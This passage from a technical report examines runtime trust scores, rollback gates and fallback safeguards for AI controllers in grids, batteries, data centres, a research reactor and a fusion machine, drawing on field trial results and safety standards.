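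The gate may be the safety component instead, since its purpose is to prevent harm. Examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that this depends on its role. In these examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that warns a control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several, is not. The distinction is narrow. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidelines behind it were still a draft when the Commission opened a consultation on 19 May 2026.

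This gives suppliers a reason to describe a trust score as an extra precaution, because a safety function carries the full set of duties. If they describe it as an extra precaution, though, they would have little basis for claiming safety credit for it elsewhere.

### Safety function or extra layer?

The argument for giving safety credit to a trust score is best developed in the car industry. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes treating a runtime monitor called FAME as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. Engineers would accept that the AI component can fail silently and take credit for the monitor's diagnostic coverage, which is the share of those failures it detects before triggering a safe state. ISO 26262 treats 90% as medium coverage and 99% as high. This approach is attractive because engineers only have to verify a small monitor instead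 of a large network.

However, coverage is an average over a list of possible faults, and nobody has a complete list for a neural network. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the disagreement alarm went off in only 2% of runs on a slippery floor. If such faults made up a tenth of the total and a monitor caught 99% of the rest, its coverage would be 89%, which is below medium. If the list omitted those faults, the calculated coverage would be 99%.

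Grosvenor and colleagues reject any credit for a model's own confidence. They accept that it is useful evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but argue that it cannot be the independent check because it shares all of the model's blind spots. Their argument is persuasive for scores based on disagreement between copies of the model, but weaker for a score that compares predictions with an independent measurement.

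On present evidence, a trust score should count only as an extra layer, at usage level C. If an owner needs to claim some credit for it, the factor of ten in IEC 61511 is a sensible maximum. Even that claim would require separate sensors and computing, and the score would have to detect at least 29 representative faults in a row without a miss. The handover is a better candidate for full credit, because engineers can build and test the path that starts the generator like any other safety function. A measured limit would trigger that path, and the trust score could trigger it earlier.

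An uncredited layer can still reduce risk considerably. Suppose the AI controller would drive the battery to the relays' limit once a year. Ignoring switch failures, three voting relays that fail 0.05% of the time would let the battery exceed the limit about once in 2,000 years. If the gate first stops nine in ten of these events, the interval becomes 20,000 years. The danger is that the owners then decide one relay is enough. With a single relay, the interval is 2,280 years if the gate works as hoped, but 228 years if the score has stopped detecting faults and no one has noticed.

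## What has been shown on real equipment?

Learned controllers have run home batteries, plasma heaters, cooling equipment and a control rod in a research reactor. The safeguards were mostly fixed limits and a conventional control system as backup. Few trials used a trust score that could take control away from the learned controller, so they are much better evidence about limits and fallbacks than about trust scores.

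### A home energy trial in Belgium

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with a real battery, solar panels and a grid meter. Electric heaters stood in for the appliances and the car charger, replaying recorded demand. Four controllers took turns:

- fixed rules of the kind that many home devices use
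- a predictive optimiser, which plans ahead using forecasts
- decision trees, chosen by a search algorithm in simulation
- a reinforcement-learning controller, which kept learning during the trial

Each controller set the power of the battery and car charger every 15 minutes. The controllers rotated between houses daily so that none benefited from having the best battery.

The same safety layer checked all four controllers. Every five seconds, it made the smallest change to their commands that would keep the house within a grid limit of 9.2 kW. If a command was too far from any allowed command, a fallback rule took over the battery, storing surplus solar power and discharging to meet demand.

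| Controller | Electricity cost over 48 days | Energy drawn or exported above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision trees | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |
| Predictive optimiser | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |

The reinforcement-learning controller did worst on both measures, but it had only 12 days in each house. It lost one euro of reward whenever its command was expected to break a limit. This penalty was more than 20 times the average cost of electricity for a 15-minute step, but the controller still didn't learn to stay within the limit in those 12 days.

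The fixed rules, not the learned controller, triggered the safety layer most often. They tended to drain the battery early. The trial required a full battery by 15:00 each day, so the battery then had to charge at full power, sometimes while the car was also charging. A high intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller is faulty, unless engineers know the rate for a conventional controller on the same equipment.

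### What the safety layer got wrong

Many of the breaches in the table happened because real batteries behaved differently from the model when nearly empty. One abruptly lost 500 W of output at 10% charge. Another could keep discharging below 10%, but if it stopped there, it would not resume discharging until it had charged back above 10%. Ruddick and colleagues found neither behaviour in the manufacturers' documentation.

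The second behaviour would be dangerous during a rollback. Suppose the example microgrid's battery had the same restriction at 30%, and the gate briefly stopped the discharge at 25% to switch controllers. The fallback controller would then have no battery power while the diesel generator started, even though the reserve calculation would show enough charge.

The layer also limited the wrong quantity. Alternating current can carry reactive power, which does no useful work but still adds to the current in the wires. A breaker responds to the total current, which depends on the apparent power:

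S = √(P² + Q²)

The layer limited only useful power, and the heaters drew more reactive power than expected. Measurements later showed that 9.2 kVA of apparent power allowed only about 8.7 kW of useful power, which implies about 3 kVAr of reactive power. At the layer's limit of 9.2 kW, the apparent power would have been about 9.7 kVA, or 5% too high. One house's main breaker, which did not depend on the layer's assumption about reactive power, tripped because the house's apparent power was too high for too long. Halfway through the trial, the team changed the layer to account for reactive power.

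The layer's software crashed in about 0.03% of its runs, or about 250 of the nearly 830,000 runs for each controller, and the team found no clear cause. Figures like this from real equipment are rare, and they are useful because a layer that has crashed cannot block anything.

Ruddick and colleagues do not report how often the fallback rule took over. It was meant to take over when a command's distance from the allowed range exceeded 1,000,000, but they give no unit. If the unit is watts, the fallback could never have acted in a house with a 9.2 kW limit. If it is watts squared, a correction of about 1 kW would have been enough to trigger it.

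### The days left out, and the faults within limits

The trial ran for 67 days, and the comparison leaves out 19 of them because of problems including a server restart, batteries that stopped responding, tripped breakers, a software error and a faulty grid meter. Excluding these days is fair when comparing electricity costs, but they are probably the most informative for judging a rollback mechanism, because a battery that does not respond to the AI controller will not respond to its replacement either.

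Some faults raised costs without necessarily breaking a limit. After a gap in the measurements, the predictive optimiser received the previous day's data in the wrong order. It forecast 300 to 400 W of solar power in the middle of the night and charged the car too fast, which added about €2 to that day's cost. In another house, decision trees trained on data from January to March had learned to charge the battery from midnight until 15:00. April to June was much sunnier, and a simulation indicated that the fixed battery rules would have saved €10.50.

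A trust score might have caught both faults. Checking the solar forecast against the time of day would have revealed the first, and measuring how far the inputs were from the winter training data might have revealed the second. The trial did not use a trust score, so this is a guess.

### Buildings, data centres and chemical plants

Other field trials lasted longer. Ruddick and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a learned controller that adjusted heating setpoints in a three-storey university building in the United States for a year. When its performance got worse, software updated a model of the building and retrained the controller offline. Performance served as a runtime score, but a drop led to a new version of the controller instead of a return to an old one. In a four-week trial in eight residential buildings, a conventional controller overrode learned commands that could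 have made the homes uncomfortable.

The best-known industrial case dates from 2018, when Google and DeepMind described an AI system that directly controlled the cooling of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The software estimated its confidence in each action and discarded the low-confidence ones. The rest had to pass checks against the operators' safety limits, once in the cloud and once in the local control system. If the AI system had a problem or the operators switched it off, conventional rules took over. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%.

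This is close to the mechanism described here, but discarding a doubtful action is milder than a rollback because the AI still chooses among the remaining actions. Cooling also leaves time to correct errors, since a building takes minutes to warm up. The 2018 account did not include the confidence threshold or the number of handovers. In 2022, DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13% from later trials at two commercial sites, but these figures don't measure how well the safeguards worked.

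A reinforcement learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, operated a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days in 2022, and the plant's owner adopted it for regular use the following year. In 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced that several of Yokogawa's AI controllers were working at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These accounts come from the companies involved. They are good evidence that learned control can run for weeks in a real plant, but they focus on energy savings and product quality rather than on how often the conventional controls had to intervene.

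### PUR-1, a small research reactor

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test in which computers in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The researchers began with an ordinary automatic control loop and added a reinforcement-learning model only in the second part of the test. The system corrected small fluctuations to hold the power steady, and nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand. The laboratory does not say how long the test lasted or how many times any protection acted. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (September 2026) described this kind of adjustment as a first for the United States.

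The strongest protection was physical. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reactor's control system sends out measurements through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Commands from outside go to separate equipment in the reactor pool, which moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil. This rod can change the reactor's power only slightly, and the commands cannot reach the three main control rods. In the microgrid, the equivalent would be to connect the AI controller only to a small second battery. Such a limit holds whatever the AI does and whatever its trust score is, but it also means that the reactor test shows little about giving an AI controller substantial authority.

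The reactor is also tiny. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to that of ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kW. An hour after shutdown, the fuel would produce only about 100 W of heat, so the reactor hardly poses the cooling problem that a large one would after a rollback.

### Scores at PUR-1

Purdue's software does contain something close to a trust score. A model predicts the next measurement, and the software calculates

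g = ν² / V

where ν is the difference between the measured and predicted values, and V is the variance expected for that difference. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.84, so a reading two standard deviations from the prediction gives g = 4 and raises an alarm. If the software checked one signal every second, and the readings were independent, that would be 180 false alarms an hour. Theos and colleagues allow for an extra margin on the threshold, and for counting alarms over time to separate a brief change from a lasting fault. They do not describe a rule that would take the rod away from the AI controller after an alarm.

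The paper also gives a rare measurement of how well such predictions match a real reactor. Over a run that twice raised the power from zero to 10% and then 65% before shutting down, predicted and measured power differed by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to possible errors in the measured effect of each control rod and to errors accumulating from several models. The mismatches in NAMAC's simulated run were below 1%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and formulas differ, but a 10% limit like NAMAC's could easily cause false shutdowns at PUR-1.

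Sending encrypted data from the reactor took about 390 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, leaving 610 for everything else. One calculation sometimes took longer than that, but only because the software also had to draw a detailed 3D picture for the operator. A gate should therefore receive its score before the display does.

Slides from the same group (Chatzidakis, 2026) outline a different kind of score for semi-autonomous control. Software forecasts the result of each possible action, rules out those that would break a safety limit, scores the rest and picks the one with the highest score. The slides do not connect this design to the Idaho test. Such a ranking does not show whether the AI should be in control, because one action always comes first, even if all of them are poor.

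### PACMAN, a framework for fusion experiments

PACMAN is a software framework that runs machine-learning models on DIII-D, a fusion machine in San Diego that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. It has run in five experiments, according to gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*. Only some of them used a learned controller:

| Experiment | Role of the AI or controller |
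|---|---|
| Plasma heating | A reinforcement-learning controller ran the heating systems |
| Bursts at the plasma's edge | A model predicted them |
| Waves driven by fast particles | The system detected and controlled them |
| Density and rotation | A predictive controller steered them to set targets |
| Tearing mode, an instability | A learned model predicted it, and fixed logic chose the response |

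*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes checks on the measurements before any model runs, such as whether a temperature is above zero or a reading is too old. If an essential measurement fails a check, the model or controller that needs it does not run in that cycle. Lower-level software can later reject a request that exceeds its configured limits, such as one for too much heating power. According to gHale, PACMAN's output stage also resolves conflicting commands and enforces hardware limits.

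These are hard checks on the inputs and outputs, and they do not measure how far the model can be trusted. A sensor stuck at a plausible value but still sending new timestamps would pass the example checks. Adding a score based on disagreement between networks would not be simple, because the main tool for installing neural networks on DIII-D does not work well with many networks running at once and limits each to a file of about 3 MB.

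PACMAN shows that checks can keep up with a very fast plant. A full cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, and the tearing-mode model gives about 200 milliseconds of warning. A gate that waited for three alarms in a row would use about 60 milliseconds of that warning. Redirecting a microwave heating beam takes about another 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, which leaves about 40. Waiting for six alarms would take about 120 milliseconds, leaving too little time for the beam to take effect.

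The experiments are short, however. A plasma on DIII-D lasts for seconds, and a five-second run contains about 250 decisions. Ending a run does not interrupt anyone's electricity supply. Faults that develop slowly, such as those caused by battery ageing or a change of season, have no time to appear within a run. Between runs, models can be replaced quickly. Installing PACMAN and its first model took months, but the second model took only a couple of days, and the developers hope to retrain and replace models weekly. If they added a trust score, a week might not be long enough to recalibrate its threshold for each new model.

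### The missing error rates

No operator of a working energy plant seems to have published both the false rollback rate and the missed detection rate of an AI controller. The home trial comes closest. It reported the number of interventions and breaches, but not which interventions were necessary.

Handovers are easy to count because the gate can log them. To find out which were needless, someone has to work out what the AI controller would have done next and whether the plant could have tolerated it. Missed detections are even harder to identify because they don't appear in the gate's log, so an operator has to find them through other evidence, such as a tripped breaker, a limit breach or an unexplained fuel bill.

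Grid companies already investigate and report misoperations of protective relays, so this kind of record-keeping is feasible. An equivalent record for an AI controller would need to include the hours of operation, the number of checks, every handover with a judgment on whether it was correct, and every fault found later by other means.
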